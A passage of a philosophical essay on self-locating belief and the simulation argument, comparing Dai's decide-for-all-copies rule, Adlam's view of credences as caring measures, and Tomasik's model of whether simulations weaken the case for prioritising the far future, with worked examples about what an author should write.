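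The case is awkward for Dai, who had suggested that a person might treat the unsimulated copy's actions as the most important because they had the most far-reaching consequences. Here, each copy gets only a moment of pleasure or pain, so the unsimulated copy's actions have no far-reaching consequences.

Suppose there are n simulated copies and one unsimulated person. With equal credence in being each of them, switching the device on has an expected value of

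[n/(n + 1)] × X + [1/(n + 1)] × Y.

If you decide for all the copies and value their experiences equally, switching it on has a total value of

nX + Y.

The total is n + 1 times the expected value, so the two always have the same sign and both methods give the same answer. With 99 simulated copies, one unit of pleasure for each of them and 50 units of pain for the unsimulated person, the expected value is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 and the total is 99 − 50 = 49. Both are positive, so switching it on is the better choice.

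The match is less simple if you don't know whether there are any simulations. Suppose there is a 10% chance that your 99 simulated copies exist, and the pain would be only 5 units. If you add across copies, the expected pleasure is 0.1 × 99 = 9.9, which outweighs the 5 units of pain, so you should switch the device on. But if you take the 10% as given and apply the indifference principle only within a world that contains the copies, your probability of being simulated is 0.1 × 0.99, or 9.9%. Switching the device on is then worth 0.099 − 0.901 × 5, or about −4.4, so you should leave it off. Averaging across the copies in each world gives the same result, so this is the same disagreement between adding and averaging that set the price of Armstrong's coupon. To get a probability that matched adding, you would have to give more credence to worlds with more copies.

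Dai's rule is harder for a purely selfish person to follow, because it requires him to assign a value to each complete history. In the history in which he switches the device on, 99 people enjoy a moment of pleasure and one is in pain. The history doesn't include how good this is for him, because all hundred call themselves "me". He could use the total for everyone in his state, but then he would be valuing the pleasure of 99 people when he is at most one of them. He could count only the unsimulated person, but he doesn't know that he is that person. A probability of being simulated would let him work out how good the history is for him.

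People who prefer updateless decision theory have noticed this gap. In another forum discussion, a participant said that he used the theory to make decisions and a separate rule for what he should expect to see. He was dissatisfied that the two were disconnected, and confused about how to predict his next experience from his present one. Wanting something "for me, whichever one I am" may not be a coherent desire, though it feels like an ordinary one to anybody deciding whether to use the switch.

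### Adlam's argument that the probabilities are goals

The philosopher Emily Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, denies that reason requires any particular probability in these cases. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. If you wake without an alarm, you may wonder what time it is. A biological process woke you when it did, and you could study that process, so your credences can reflect what you know about it. She calls this uncertainty only superficially about your location. Dr. Evil's uncertainty is "pure". There are physical facts about both Dr. Evil and Dup, but no process made the person reading the message one of them rather than the other, so a probability of being Dup can't describe how such a process tends to turn out.

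It could still be useful for making decisions, but Adlam argues that its only role there is to express what a person wants. She adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert. Scientists make five copies of you, destroy the original, and keep the copies in comas for a year. They randomly assign the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and feed each in proportion to its number, so the copies wake with very different masses. Before learning anything about its own mass, each copy has to bet on its number. Since the copies are all in the same state, they all bet the same way. If they want the largest total winnings, they should bet on 1, because two copies will then win. If they instead value winnings in proportion to the mass of the copy that receives them, they should bet on 10, as long as the heaviest copy has more than twice the mass of each of the two lightest.

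Adlam has a more natural example than valuing people by mass. Random motions of matter might occasionally form a "Boltzmann brain", which has experiences just like yours for a moment and then falls apart. Some physical theories imply that such brains greatly outnumber people. If you had to bet on whether you were one, you might reasonably ignore what the brains would win, because they won't last long enough to enjoy it. You would then bet that you are a person, even if nearly everyone with your experiences was a Boltzmann brain.

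The general formula is simple. Suppose copy i wins Wᵢ under some way of betting, and you give its winnings a weight of cᵢ. You want the largest value of

c₁W₁ + c₂W₂ + … + cₙWₙ.

If you divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, the results add up to one, and you act exactly as if they were your credences. In an ordinary bet, you can know that you want to win money and still not know whether the die is loaded. Here, once you have decided whose winnings matter and how much, there is nothing left to find out. Adlam says that such credences work as a "caring measure" and that no rule of practical reason requires you to care about all the copies equally, and notes that Armstrong makes a similar observation.

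This is a good reply to Bostrom's argument from betting. Almost everyone wins by following the indifference principle, but that is a reason to follow it only if you want as many people as possible to win, and most gamblers care about their own winnings. A gambler also can't show that the policy pays off for him over many rounds, because if he could keep track of himself from one round to the next, he could identify himself by his past results, and his uncertainty would no longer be pure. Adlam says that people who use the simulation argument should conclude only that if you care equally about all subjectively identical copies of yourself, you should assign a high credence to being in a simulation.

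In Adlam's terms, the Dr. Evil who refuses to surrender acts as though he were certain of being the original. This isn't a mistake, because he gives Dup no weight. The formula for the device likewise expresses equal concern for every copy.

Someone who still assigns probabilities here could answer that beliefs should aim at truth, regardless of their use. Adlam replies that a rule for reaching true beliefs has to be good for someone, so we must again choose whose results count. This seems to be her strongest point against treating an even split as a discovery about the world, but it is less convincing as advice to a frightened person. If the force had made 99 duplicates and would torture them all, Adlam's view would allow Dr. Evil to refuse without fearing for himself. Most people who read such a message would be terrified, and it is hard to believe that their fear would only be concern for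 99 strangers.

### Manipulating the probability

Elga was not entirely comfortable with his own conclusion either, because it could make the fate of the Earth depend on a "brain race". If the indifference principle is correct, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state as his and all facing torture if they surrendered. On receiving the message, he would think he was probably one of those brains and refuse. The force could respond with thousands of brains that faced torture if they refused, and Dr. Evil with millions more of his own.

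A more recent forum post uses this worry to argue against relying on the probabilities. In its example, humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly answers questions about what people will observe. Neighbouring aliens demand territory, and the humans ask how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and if they give in. The Oracle works out that most beings in its position are in simulations whose makers want to influence Oracles elsewhere, and that these simulators will reward giving in. It therefore predicts that the president will be pleased with a surrender. In the unsimulated world, the humans surrender, receive no reward, and lose the planets to the aliens.

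The Oracle is right in most of the places where it makes its prediction, so it hasn't lied or miscalculated. According to the post, the problem is the question, which asked for a probability without considering how much was at stake in each place. Suppose there are 999 simulations and one unsimulated world. Giving in gains 1 in each simulation and loses 1,000,000 in the unsimulated world, where large parts of a universe depend on the decision. The probability of a good result is 99.9%, but the total value of giving in is 999 − 1,000,000 = −999,001. To change this decision, the simulators would have to run over a million such simulations or offer much larger rewards. In the post's view, a sufficiently large reward would be a fair deal rather than a trick.

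He makes his own decisions in the same way. While writing the post, he thought he was probably in a small simulation, because simulators might be especially curious about what people think when they consider the simulation hypothesis. He thought there was a decent chance he would see a message of thanks in the sky before the simulators switched him off. But he wouldn't have accepted a $100 bet that the message would appear, because if he won, his world would be about to end and the money would be worthless to him.

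This shows that it is a mistake to act on the probability alone, but not that one should ignore it, because someone who multiplies the probability of each situation by what is at stake there will also refuse to give in. Considering the stakes doesn't protect a selfish Dr. Evil, though. Torture is as bad for a brain in a vat as for the man on the moon, so anyone who can create enough brains can still coerce him. The same is true of a Dr. Evil who decides for all his copies and values them equally. He escapes the brain race only if he gives the extra brains little weight, and Dai's rule by itself doesn't require this.

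### Choosing so as to learn that one is simulated

Some people would go further and try to make it more likely that they are simulated. *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin*, by the forum member crmflynn, starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. "Two-boxers" take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the boxes. "One-boxers" take only the second, because people who do so nearly always get the $1,000,000. The title also refers to the theologian John Calvin, some of whose followers tried to live like people God had already chosen to save.

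Bostrom pointed out that if we ran our own ancestor simulations, this would be strong evidence against the first two of his three propositions, and we would have to conclude that we were simulated ourselves. The post therefore suggests working towards simulations in which people enjoy a long and pleasant afterlife, because success would be evidence that we already live in one. A one-boxer could treat this as a reason to help, much as he treats the likely million as a reason to take only one box. A two-boxer would not, but he should still become more confident of an afterlife when he sees the one-boxers at work. In an illustration with invented numbers, someone who knows the simulation argument starts with a 1% credence in an afterlife, which rises to 2% on reading the post, 4% when many people start raising money, and 50% when humanity turns the simulations on. One commenter said that an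 increase from one tiny probability to another wouldn't matter, and the post's author didn't claim that the afterlife was likely.

This differs from deciding for all one's copies. The post specifies that the simulations need not recreate anyone and would contain new people, who might not decide as you do. The only connection is that your choice is evidence about what earlier civilisations chose. In a related discussion, a forum member relied on copies, arguing that all versions of a person would agree on whether to support such a project. His opponent replied that each person is either simulated or not, and that being uncertain about it gives nobody the power to change it. That seems correct, but it will not persuade a one-boxer, who already accepts that the contents of the boxes are fixed.

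The evidence may also be weaker than it looks. *Simulation expectation*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, rejects the common view that running many simulations ourselves must raise the odds that we are in one. A remark of Bostrom's suggests why it might not. A simulated civilisation that ran its own simulations might need too much computing power from its simulators, who would then stop it before it got that far. If simulators usually did this, a civilisation that managed to run many simulations would have some evidence that nobody was simulating it.

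### Where the two methods differ

A person who assigns a probability to being simulated and a person who decides for all their copies can usually match each other's choices. Suppose there are 99 simulated copies, and what each one does matters a hundredth as much as what the unsimulated person does. The first person compares a 1% chance of a stake of 1 with a 99% chance of a stake of 0.01, and the second compares 1 with 99 × 0.01. Both give the unsimulated world slightly more weight, by 100 to 99. Brian Tomasik also gets matching ratios from the two methods in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*.

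Their underlying disagreement is about whether a complete description of the world can leave out something a person could reasonably care about. Such a description includes who launches the bomb and whom the force tortures, but not which of them is you. Someone who has accepted Dai's rule doesn't count that as a further fact, and thinks asking for its probability is at best another way of asking how much each copy matters. But someone who wants to avoid the torture himself considers it the fact he most needs, and will want the best estimate of it he can get.

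Deciding as one person who may be simulated, rather than for all of one's copies, rarely makes a difference to an author, because most of the good or harm in an essay happens to other people. If he knows how many copies he has and his decision doesn't change that number, he will choose the same essay whether he adds up the effects of all the copies' essays or multiplies the effects of one by a probability. It can make a difference if he is writing to win the simulators' favour, as Hanson advises. An author who would be equally glad for any of his copies to receive the reward can still add up the benefits, but one who wants it for himself will also consider how likely he is to get it.

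## Writing for the unsimulated world

Dai's 2010 comment under *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* ends by allowing that an author might almost entirely ignore his simulated copies. Dai wrote that, depending on your preferences, you might think the decisions of "the copy in 2010", the unsimulated one, have the most important and far-reaching consequences, and so "act mostly as if that was the only copy". Such an author still decides for all his copies, but he writes much as he would if there were no simulators.

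### The copy with the longest reach

Suppose an engineer has time to write either a warning about where her city buried radioactive waste, which could protect people there for thousands of years, or a comic column for the weekend paper. Say the warning does 1,000,000 units of good in the unsimulated world and none in a simulation that stops next month, while the column does 1 unit of good in any world. If she has 10,000 simulated copies, the warning does 1,000,000 units of good in total and the column does 10,001, so she should write the warning.

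She doesn't have to believe that she is unsimulated. If she gave equal credence to being each of the 10,001 engineers, she would be 99.99% confident of being in a simulation, and the warning would still be the better choice. Let U be the amount by which the warning beats the column in the unsimulated world, s the amount by which the column beats the warning in each simulation, and n the number of simulated copies. She should write the warning if

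U > n × s,

and this condition contains no probability of being one copy or another. If she acted on the probability alone, she would make the same mistake as the humans who consulted the Oracle, and nobody would write the warning. *Are we so good to simulate* treats "figure out where you are, then act accordingly" as only an approximation to following the best policy, and here the approximation fails badly.

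Her preferences determine U and s. If she cares equally about people in every world, U may still be large because the unsimulated world lasts longer. If she cares little about what happens inside simulations, s is small however many copies she has. Dai's phrase covers both cases, but only the first depends on what simulations are like. With the numbers above, the column would become the slightly better choice once she had a million copies.

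There are reasons to expect U to be large. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik argues that most simulations are probably short, because simulators could run many short ones with the computing power needed for one long one. A simulation that continued until its inhabitants built a planet-sized computer would probably need at least a planet-sized computer to run it. The unsimulated Earth has no such limit, and Tomasik uses an estimate by Bostrom that about 10^52 people might live in its future. But Dai later suggested in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that simulations of our universe may run in universes with far greater computing resources, and that we might be able to escape some of these simulations. A simulated copy could then have more influence than an unsimulated one.

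### Napoleon and his imitators

The best-known version of this argument comes from Jaan Tallinn's *Why Now?* (2012), a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Tallinn credited the argument to Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute behind the conference. Suppose you think you are Napoleon, but you know that most people who think so are in mental institutions. According to Vassar, you should still behave like Napoleon, because "on the off chance that you are, your actions matter a lot".

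This is good advice only if everybody else loses little by imitating Napoleon. Suppose there are 10,000 patients, and the real Napoleon does 1,000,000 units of good by acting as Napoleon. If each patient misses dinner because of the act and loses 10 units, the total loss is 100,000 and the policy is worth having. If each patient gets hurt leading an imaginary charge and loses 200 units, the total loss is 2,000,000 and the policy does more harm than good. An author's situation is usually closer to the first case, since a simulated copy who writes a serious essay for a future that never comes has mostly lost some time. The copy loses more if its simulators would have rewarded something else.

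The patients also aren't Napoleon's copies. He has better evidence than they do, such as an army that obeys him, and his choices don't determine theirs. An author has no such evidence to distinguish her from her simulated copies, and her choices do determine what they write. Tallinn himself says that some of our copies are in the physical universe, where their actions have lasting consequences, and that in a deterministic world they can only mirror what we do. He thinks it would be crazy to abandon them by behaving as if we were in a simulation about to end.

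Earlier in the talk, Tallinn tells a story about a programmer called Fred. Scientists duplicate Fred and his room while he sleeps, then merge the two rooms the following night. Fred remembers one uneventful day. Tallinn thinks it would be absurd for Fred to ask that day whether he is in the left or right room, because he is in both. This view is close to Dai's rule. It makes Tallinn's version of the argument stronger than Vassar's, because Fred acts in both rooms and doesn't have to bet on a slim chance of being in the one that matters.

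Tallinn gave the argument as the second of two reasons for behaving as though we lived in an ordinary physical universe, not as a way to dismiss simulators. His first reason was that simulators presumably care about the results of their simulations, so we can influence their world by what we do.

Vassar and Tallinn both assume that there is an unsimulated original. But simulators who had lost most of their historical records might fill the gaps with invented people, and an invented author would have no unsimulated copy. A participant in a later forum discussion accepted that we might have none, but thought we could still do the most good in the possibilities where we have at least one. That seems right as long as an author can't tell which case she is in, and loses little by writing for the unsimulated world if she has no copy there.

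### Simulations as records

In the same discussion, another commenter argued that later minds would simulate us mainly because we live near a moment of great influence in the original history, and they would want to know what happened. On this view, the simulations are extremely detailed memories. The commenter thought that someone inside one can be thankful for the extra existence, but should concentrate on the original period, because that is where the influence is. *Are we so good to simulate* similarly holds that the purpose of simulations is to find out what happens in a timeline, and compares using one to obtain intellectual labour to building the Matrix to generate energy.

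Tallinn describes a way such simulations could become very numerous. Superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than people, might be too far apart to communicate, so they might simulate one another instead. To find an interesting partner, one of them could simulate a history until it produces a superintelligence, then go back a step, change something and run it again. A past that several histories share has to be simulated only once, so the number of simulated moments grows exponentially as the creation of the superintelligence approaches. On this account, small differences in our period lead to very different outcomes, which is why we have many simulated counterparts and also why the actions of the unsimulated people matter.

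The person who started the discussion replied that he could imagine hundreds of other stories. In one, people in the unsimulated world ask a friendly AI to recreate past eras, and they replace any simulation in which AI turns out badly with a paradise. If a simulated altruist knew this, they should try to make AI turn out badly.

Stories like this are a fair objection to the claim that simulations are mostly records, but they don't help an author who wants to write for simulators, since she would have to know which story she was in. The commenter answered, much as Bostrom had, that we understand simulators too poorly to let their opinion guide us. This is probably the best reason for leaving them out. An author knows something about what her ordinary readers need, and very little about what a simulator would do with her page. The simulators' response could still matter, but she can't tell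 which way to write to improve it.

An author who writes for the unsimulated world may also reach some simulators without trying. If they are the successors of her unsimulated copy's readers, her essay can influence the civilisation they grow up in, long before they simulate anyone.

### Is this Pascal's wager?

One reader of Dai's comment had sometimes found this way of thinking tempting, but distrusted it because it looked too much like Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the reward is infinite if God exists and little is lost if not. Dai replied that he didn't put a probability on being simulated because the decision may determine whether the simulations exist, and he asked the reader to explain the comparison.

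The reader then argued that you should believe you are unsimulated, whatever the evidence. On this argument, the belief is useful if it is true, because it motivates you, and if you are simulated, you are no use to the real world anyway.

Dai doesn't make that argument, which would be a bad one. The engineer who writes the warning gives more weight to one set of consequences than to another, without changing her opinion about where she is. Someone who insures a house likewise doesn't have to believe it will burn down. Evidence still matters to the engineer. If she learned that the unsimulated world would end next month, the warning would lose its value and she should write the column.

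The step from many copies to the unsimulated one doesn't rely on a huge reward outweighing a tiny probability, which is another reason people distrust the wager. If the simulations replay a real history, the unsimulated engineer certainly exists and makes the same decision. She is only one of 10,001 copies, but the reward doesn't depend on an event with a probability of one in 10,001.

A small probability may still enter the calculation elsewhere. The 1,000,000 units might represent a one-in-a-billion chance that the warning survives and prevents an enormous disaster. The engineer would then be multiplying a tiny probability by a huge benefit, which is what makes people suspicious of Pascal's wager. Dai's answer meets the charge of believing what is convenient, but it doesn't justify this multiplication. Anyone who writes for the distant future faces the same objection, with or without simulations.

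Tomasik compares the focus on the distant future to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger claims to control the fate of an unimaginable number of people and asks for $5. He considers this focus a mild case, because the claim about the future is vastly more probable than the mugger's. Yudkowsky, who invented the term, regretted that people had come to use it for any proposal with high stakes, even when the probability was not low.

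Considering copies offers one way to resist Pascal's mugger. A universe with enough computing power for N victims probably also has room for a number of fake muggings proportional to N. The chance that a given mugger is genuine is then roughly k/N for some constant k, so the expected number of people saved is (k/N) × N = k, however large N is. Similar reasoning reduces the influence we seem to have over the future. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that each experience in the unsimulated world also occurs in 10^20 ancestor simulations. Someone who might be any of these people must divide their expected influence over the future by about 10^20. If 10^52 future people are at stake, this still leaves 10^32, and Yudkowsky allowed that the influence might remain large.

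### A defence in four steps

Tomasik reports a defence of the long run that tries to avoid this dilution:

1. My picture of the world could be wrong, so there is a non-negligible probability that I am not in a simulation.
2. There is therefore a non-negligible probability that my long-run efforts have astronomical effects.
3. My short-term efforts can't have astronomical effects.
4. So the long run dominates in expectation.

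Tomasik replies that this might work for someone who considers himself only one of his copies. But if that person's reasoning determines what all the copies do, the third step is false, because every copy repeats any good deed the person does for people nearby, and there may be astronomically many copies. Tomasik thinks a 1% probability of simulations, or even 0.01%, is enough.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that nobody runs any simulations and a 99% chance that the engineer has 100 million simulated copies. If she thinks of herself as one person and takes these chances as given, her probability of being unsimulated is slightly above 1%, and more copies would not bring it below 1%. The warning is then worth about 10,000 and the column about 1. If she decides for all her copies, the warning is worth 1,000,000, because the unsimulated engineer exists in either case. But the column is worth about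 0.99 × 100,000,000, or 99 million, so she should write it.

Tomasik's reply is correct for an author who adds up effects across copies. An author who averages them within each world can keep the third step, since repeating a deed doesn't raise the average. Even for the first author, the reply rules out a quick argument for favoring the long term but doesn't show that the short term matters more. With 10,000 copies instead of 100 million, the warning would still be worth about 100 times as much as the column. Tomasik himself thinks the long term probably still matters more, though by much less than its supporters suppose. His reply is also about the people around each copy, so it gives the engineer no reason to write for the simulators.

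### What such an author writes

An author who accepts this position should choose subjects whose importance depends on the world continuing. Examples include the buried waste, the design of a constitution, and an irreversible mistake that a laboratory is about to make. She has no special reason to write about a subject that would interest only somebody watching the simulation from outside.

Her readers are the people who can use the text in the unsimulated world. The warning is for the city's present officials and for whoever lives there in 3,000 years, who will need more explanation than the officials. She should do what she would do if she had never heard of simulations: give the location in a form that doesn't depend on street names, say how she knows what is in the ground, and leave copies where they are likely to survive.

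The same goes for style. Hanson's advice to be dramatic and entertaining applies only as far as it helps ordinary readers pay attention and remember. She has no reason to include asides to the simulators or clever passages meant to make them keep the simulation running. She can also leave her private drafts untidy, since nobody in the unsimulated world will read them, even if simulators might be able to.

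## Helping the people around every copy

An author who writes for the unsimulated world leaves out the good that each simulated copy could do for the people around it. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how best to reduce suffering, tried to estimate how much that good is worth. In his 2016 paper *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, he argues against what he calls far-future fanaticism, the view that the short-term effects of our actions are negligible compared with their effects on the next few billion years. He says he probably held something like this view until about 2013.

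If most simulations are short, a project to improve the distant future achieves nothing in the short ones, while helping nearby people and animals does good in every simulation where they exist.

Tomasik compares two projects meant to reduce the suffering of wild animals. One replaces lawns with gravel, so that fewer insects live and suffer there. The other spreads the idea that running detailed simulations of ecosystems is wrong, because of the suffering they would contain. He pretends that the gravel matters only in the short run and the idea only in the long run, although in practice each would have some effect on both.

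### The variables

The unit is the "sent-year", which is the amount of experience in one year of a typical human life, weighted by the complexity of the mind that has it. If a fly has a hundredth of a human's sentience, a year of its life is 0.01 sent-years. The model uses these quantities:

- C is the number of civilisations that are about to colonise space.
- N is the average number of sent-years of computation that such a civilisation goes on to run. (Bostrom's N counted simulations instead.)
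- E is the number of sent-years of life on Earth in the near term, say the next century or two.
- f_E is the fraction of E that is human.
- f_C is the fraction of the C civilisations that began as biological humans on Earth.
- f_N is the fraction of all later computation that consists of people who think they are humans on Earth, in simulations that include most of the planet's people and animals.
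- T is how much more it matters to influence a sent-year in the far future than one today. It may be well above 1, because digital minds could have more intense experiences and we could have more control over them.
- D is a discount for how much harder it is to help somebody in the far future than somebody now.

### The same ratio from both methods

Tomasik first reasons as one person who may be simulated, using the self-sampling assumption. Across all the civilisations there are C × f_C × E × f_E sent-years of unsimulated human life on Earth and C × N × f_N of simulated human life. The probability of being unsimulated is the unsimulated share:

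P_b = (f_C × E × f_E) / (f_C × E × f_E + N × f_N).

If he is unsimulated, a long-run project can affect N sent-years, each worth T, with a discount of D. If he is simulated, it achieves nothing, so its expected value is L = P_b × N × T × D. A short-run project affects E sent-years in either case, so S = E. Therefore

L/S = P_b × N × T × D / E.

He then repeats the calculation for all his copies at once. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik had already adopted this approach from Dai and Armstrong, arguing that choices belong to the algorithm that all the copies run.

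Let f_y be the fraction of all these human sent-years that belong to his copies. It should be about the same in simulations as outside them, because a full simulation of Earth in 2016 contains about seven billion people and one of them is him. Every copy carries out the long-run project, but only the unsimulated ones gain anything by it:

L = (f_y × C × f_C × E × f_E) × (N × T × D).

The short-run project works for every copy:

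S = (f_y × C × f_C × E × f_E + f_y × C × N × f_N) × E.

When he divides L by S, f_y and C cancel, leaving P_b × N × T × D / E, as before. The second method multiplies both L and S by the total number of copies, so their ratio doesn't change.

Tomasik illustrates this with a picture of a small universe. It contains four civilisations, one of them ours, which between them run 26 Earth-sized blocks of computation. Three of these blocks are simulations of Earth. There are then one real Earth and three simulated ones, so P_b is 1/4. N is 26/4, or 6.5 times E, and

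L/S = 1/4 × 6.5 × T × D ≈ 1.6 × T × D.

Counting copies gives the same answer, since the long-run project affects 6.5E sent-years once and the short-run project affects E sent-years four times. If future experiences are no more important than present ones (T = 1), the short-run project is better whenever D is below about 0.6. Our own civilisation runs eight blocks of computation in the picture, but Tomasik uses the average of 6.5 because we don't know in advance whether we will have a large future or none.

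The result holds even if simulated people aren't exact copies of unsimulated ones. Suppose all the simulated people run one algorithm, the unsimulated people run a slightly different one, and nobody can tell which they are running. Tomasik gives each algorithm a probability of one half, so L and S both contain a factor of one half, which cancels. If every simulated person runs a different algorithm, the first method applies directly. He hasn't checked every case, but he considers the result fairly robust.

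### Why a bigger future doesn't settle it

The usual argument for the long run relies on N being enormous. To see what N does here, one can substitute the formula for P_b and rearrange:

L/S = (T × D × f_C) / (f_C × E/N + f_N/f_E).

Let F be the fraction of all later computation, in sent-years, that goes into full simulations of planets on the verge of colonising space, including their animals. If simulators divide their attention among such planets in proportion to how common they are, then f_N/f_E equals f_C × F, and the formula becomes

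L/S = (T × D) / (E/N + F).

As N grows, E/N shrinks towards zero, but F stays constant. Tomasik thinks E/N might be below 10^-30. If F is much larger than that, the ratio is roughly T × D / F, which does not depend on N. A civilisation with a thousand times as much computing power has a thousand times as much future to influence, but it also runs a thousand times as many simulations in which somebody could help a neighbour.

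This seems to me­thodically weaken the strongest claim for the long run, but only if F really is larger than E/N.

If nobody ever simulates such planets, F is zero and the ratio is T × D × N/E, so the long run matters astronomically more.

### Ten million to one

Tomasik acknowledges that his estimates are guesses. He set them above what he would consider reasonable medians, because a few extreme possibilities can account for most of an expected value.

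He sets the discount D at 10^-3. In the short run, he might be 75% confident that a project reduces the number of wild animals and 25% that it increases it, for a net of 50 percentage points. On far-future questions, the split is roughly 53% to 47%, for a net of 6 points, or about a tenth as much. He reduces D by another factor of 100 because later generations, or the AI systems they build, may undo whatever we achieve. He allows that people who want to prevent human extinction might use a smaller discount, since survival is less likely to be undone over time than a change in values.

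He sets T at 10^4. This would be right if 0.01% of future experience were 100 million times as intense as ours and the rest were negligible.

He sets F at 10^-6. He supposes that one part in 10,000 of future experience occurs in ancestor simulations, which would be the expected share if there were a 0.05% chance of civilisations devoting 20% to them. He then supposes that 1% of those simulations cover the period just before a civilisation colonises space. (The heading above this estimate in the 2016 PDF has "T" where it should have "F".) With these figures,

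L/S ≈ 10^4 × 10^-3 / 10^-6 = 10^7.

The long run is ten million times as important, far less than 10^30 times. Tomasik considers the question open because other plausible inputs would put the ratio below 1 and the model itself could be wrong. He expects the long run to remain more important after further study, and favours a mix of short-run work, long-run work and research into the question.

### Where the answer changes

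The short run outweighs the long run when F is greater than T × D. The table gives L/S for several values of D and F, with T fixed at 10^4.

| | F = 10^-10 | F = 10^-6 | F = 10^-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 10^-3 | 10^11 | 10^7 | 1,000 |
| D = 10^-6 | 10^8 | 10^4 | 1 |
| D = 10^-9 | 10^5 | 10 | 0.001 |

With Tomasik's values of T and D, changing F alone can't reverse the result, because T × D is 10 and F, being a fraction, can't exceed 1. But T and F aren't independent. If civilisations spent nearly all their computing power on simulating planets like ours, the average future experience would be much like a present one, and T would be close to 1. The ratio would then be about 0.001, favouring the short run by a thousand to one.

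Short-term helping would also have more impact if civilisations rarely got far enough to run much computation, as in Bostrom's first proposition. With no simulations, T at 1, D still at 10^-3, and a future containing only 100 times as much experience as the near term, L/S would be 0.1. Tomasik thinks it unlikely that nearly all civilisations fail in this way.

The two methods give the same ratio when the number of copies is known, but different ratios when F is uncertain, as they did for the pleasure-and-pain device. Suppose there is a 99% chance that F is zero and a 1% chance that it is 10^-6, and that E/N is 10^-30. Someone who adds up effects across copies uses the expected value of F, which is 10^-8, and gets a ratio of about 10^9. Someone who thinks of himself as one person, and takes the 99% as given, is almost certainly unsimulated with a vast future ahead, and gets about 10^31.

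*Simulation expectation* supports the idea that a small chance of simulations can matter a great deal. Our descendants may be unlikely to simulate this century, but they could run so many simulations of it that the expected number of simulated people is high. Relying on this is somewhat ironic, since a small chance of an enormous number is also what made the long run look so important. Tomasik replies that it is reasonably likely, not just barely possible, that advanced civilisations will run many simulations of people on Earth.

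*Should altruists prioritize the far future* accepts that we should reason as if we controlled all our copies, but doubts that the short run is much easier to influence, since effects on wild animals, for example, are usually chaotic. That doubt would make D larger and favour the long run. Yet the essay favours the long run by a factor of about ten at most, and estimates that 92% of expected suffering, weighted by copies, lies more than a thousand years away. The factor is much lower because the essay is more sceptical that the stakes are astronomical. Besides simulations, it mentions that something may destroy almost all civilisations shortly before they build superintelligence. The percentages are overall judgements rather than the results of a formula, so they are hard to test against Tomasik's.

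The figure of ten million is also based only on each project's intended effects. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik points out that short-run charities have long-run side effects too, and he concludes that long-run charities probably aren't even thousands of times better. If replacing lawns did a thousandth as much for the distant future as the campaign against simulated ecosystems, the campaign could be at most a thousand times as valuable, whatever F was.

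### What if the simulations are long?

In the model, simulated copies have no long future. But they could also influence the long run if an unsimulated civilisation ran two simulations, each a fifth as large as its own history, and both continued far into the age of space colonisation.

Tomasik answers that F already covers this case. Almost all the experience in a long simulation comes after its inhabitants have colonised space, and F includes only the experience before that. If the earlier period made up 10^-20 of each simulation, F would be about 10^-20, and with his other guesses L/S would be 10^21. The objection therefore amounts to claiming that F is extremely small, and he thinks nobody should be confident of that.

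He has several reasons to expect many short simulations. Most computer processes and companies are short-lived, though a few last very long, and simulations may follow the same pattern. A simulation that starts from known conditions may drift further from the real history the longer it runs. Simulators may be especially interested in the period when a civilisation is about to colonise space, because so much depends on it. Long simulations may also contain simulations of their own, which must be smaller, so some of our copies could live in short simulations inside long ones.

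None of this shows that F is as high as 10^-6. A civilisation with nearly unlimited computing power might simulate every early planet it found interesting and still use only a tiny fraction of its resources. Even then, Tomasik thinks F would probably not fall below about 10^-15 or 10^-20, because a few civilisations might value ancestor simulations for their own sake and keep making more. If F is 10^-15, his other figures put the long run ahead by a factor of 10^16, so the estimate of F affects the result more than any other in the model.

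Long simulations can't add much to L directly. A civilisation with N sent-years of computation can't produce more than N sent-years of simulated future, and would probably produce far less because it would want to compute other things too. So, on average, counting the futures inside simulations could at most double L.

### What if there is hardly anyone else in them?

Short simulations support Tomasik's argument only if they contain somebody to help. He calls simulations of a single person (me-simulations) "solipsist", and simulations of a few people in a small area, such as Hanson's party, "solipsish". The computing power needed to simulate seven billion people together could instead run about seven billion simulations of one person. If most of a person's copies live in solipsist or solipsish simulations, most of those copies help nobody by donating to distant strangers.

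Tomasik thinks this justifies giving slightly more weight to people one can see, but not much more. Civilisations that repeatedly simulate one particular person are probably rarer than those that simulate many different people, including that person. It may also be hard to imitate someone's friends convincingly without simulating them. Those friends would behave more believably if they had detailed friends of their own, so it might be easiest to simulate everybody.

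Animals are easier to leave out of simulations. Tomasik suggests that there might be 5 or 20 times as many simulations of a few people without detailed wild animals as there are with them. This would reduce the value of helping animals but wouldn't come close to eliminating it.

The total good an action does depends on the number of copies multiplied by what each can achieve. Suppose an author has 100 copies in full simulations, where a public appeal would help 10,000 strangers, and 2,000 copies in simulations of a single building with ten other people. The appeal would help 1,000,000 people in total. Helping the ten people in the building would help 21,000, because they exist in all 2,100 simulations, so the author should write the appeal. If there were a million of the small simulations, helping the people in the building would do more good, because there would be about ten million of them.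 Tomasik doesn't claim to know where the product is highest.

His total also assumes that helping a thousand identical people in a thousand simulations is a thousand times as good as helping one. People who discount duplicates, or give less weight to minds that are harder to locate in the universe, would get a smaller S, though they may get a smaller L too.

If projects like the gravel lawns leave simulators with fewer insects to compute, the simulators may use the spare computing power to run more simulations, with more insects in them. Tomasik finds this worrying but doubts that it would cancel the benefit, because weather, soil and water may take up most of the computing power. Slaughtering farm animals more humanely avoids the problem, since it prevents suffering without freeing much computing power.

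### Writing for people who can use it soon

The readers most copies share are the people around them now. Suppose a nurse can write either a guide to treating burns at home or an essay on running hospitals in a civilisation that spans many planets. Her contemporaries can use the guide this year, both in the unsimulated world and in every full simulation. The essay can have the effect she hopes for only in a world that lasts long enough to have such hospitals.

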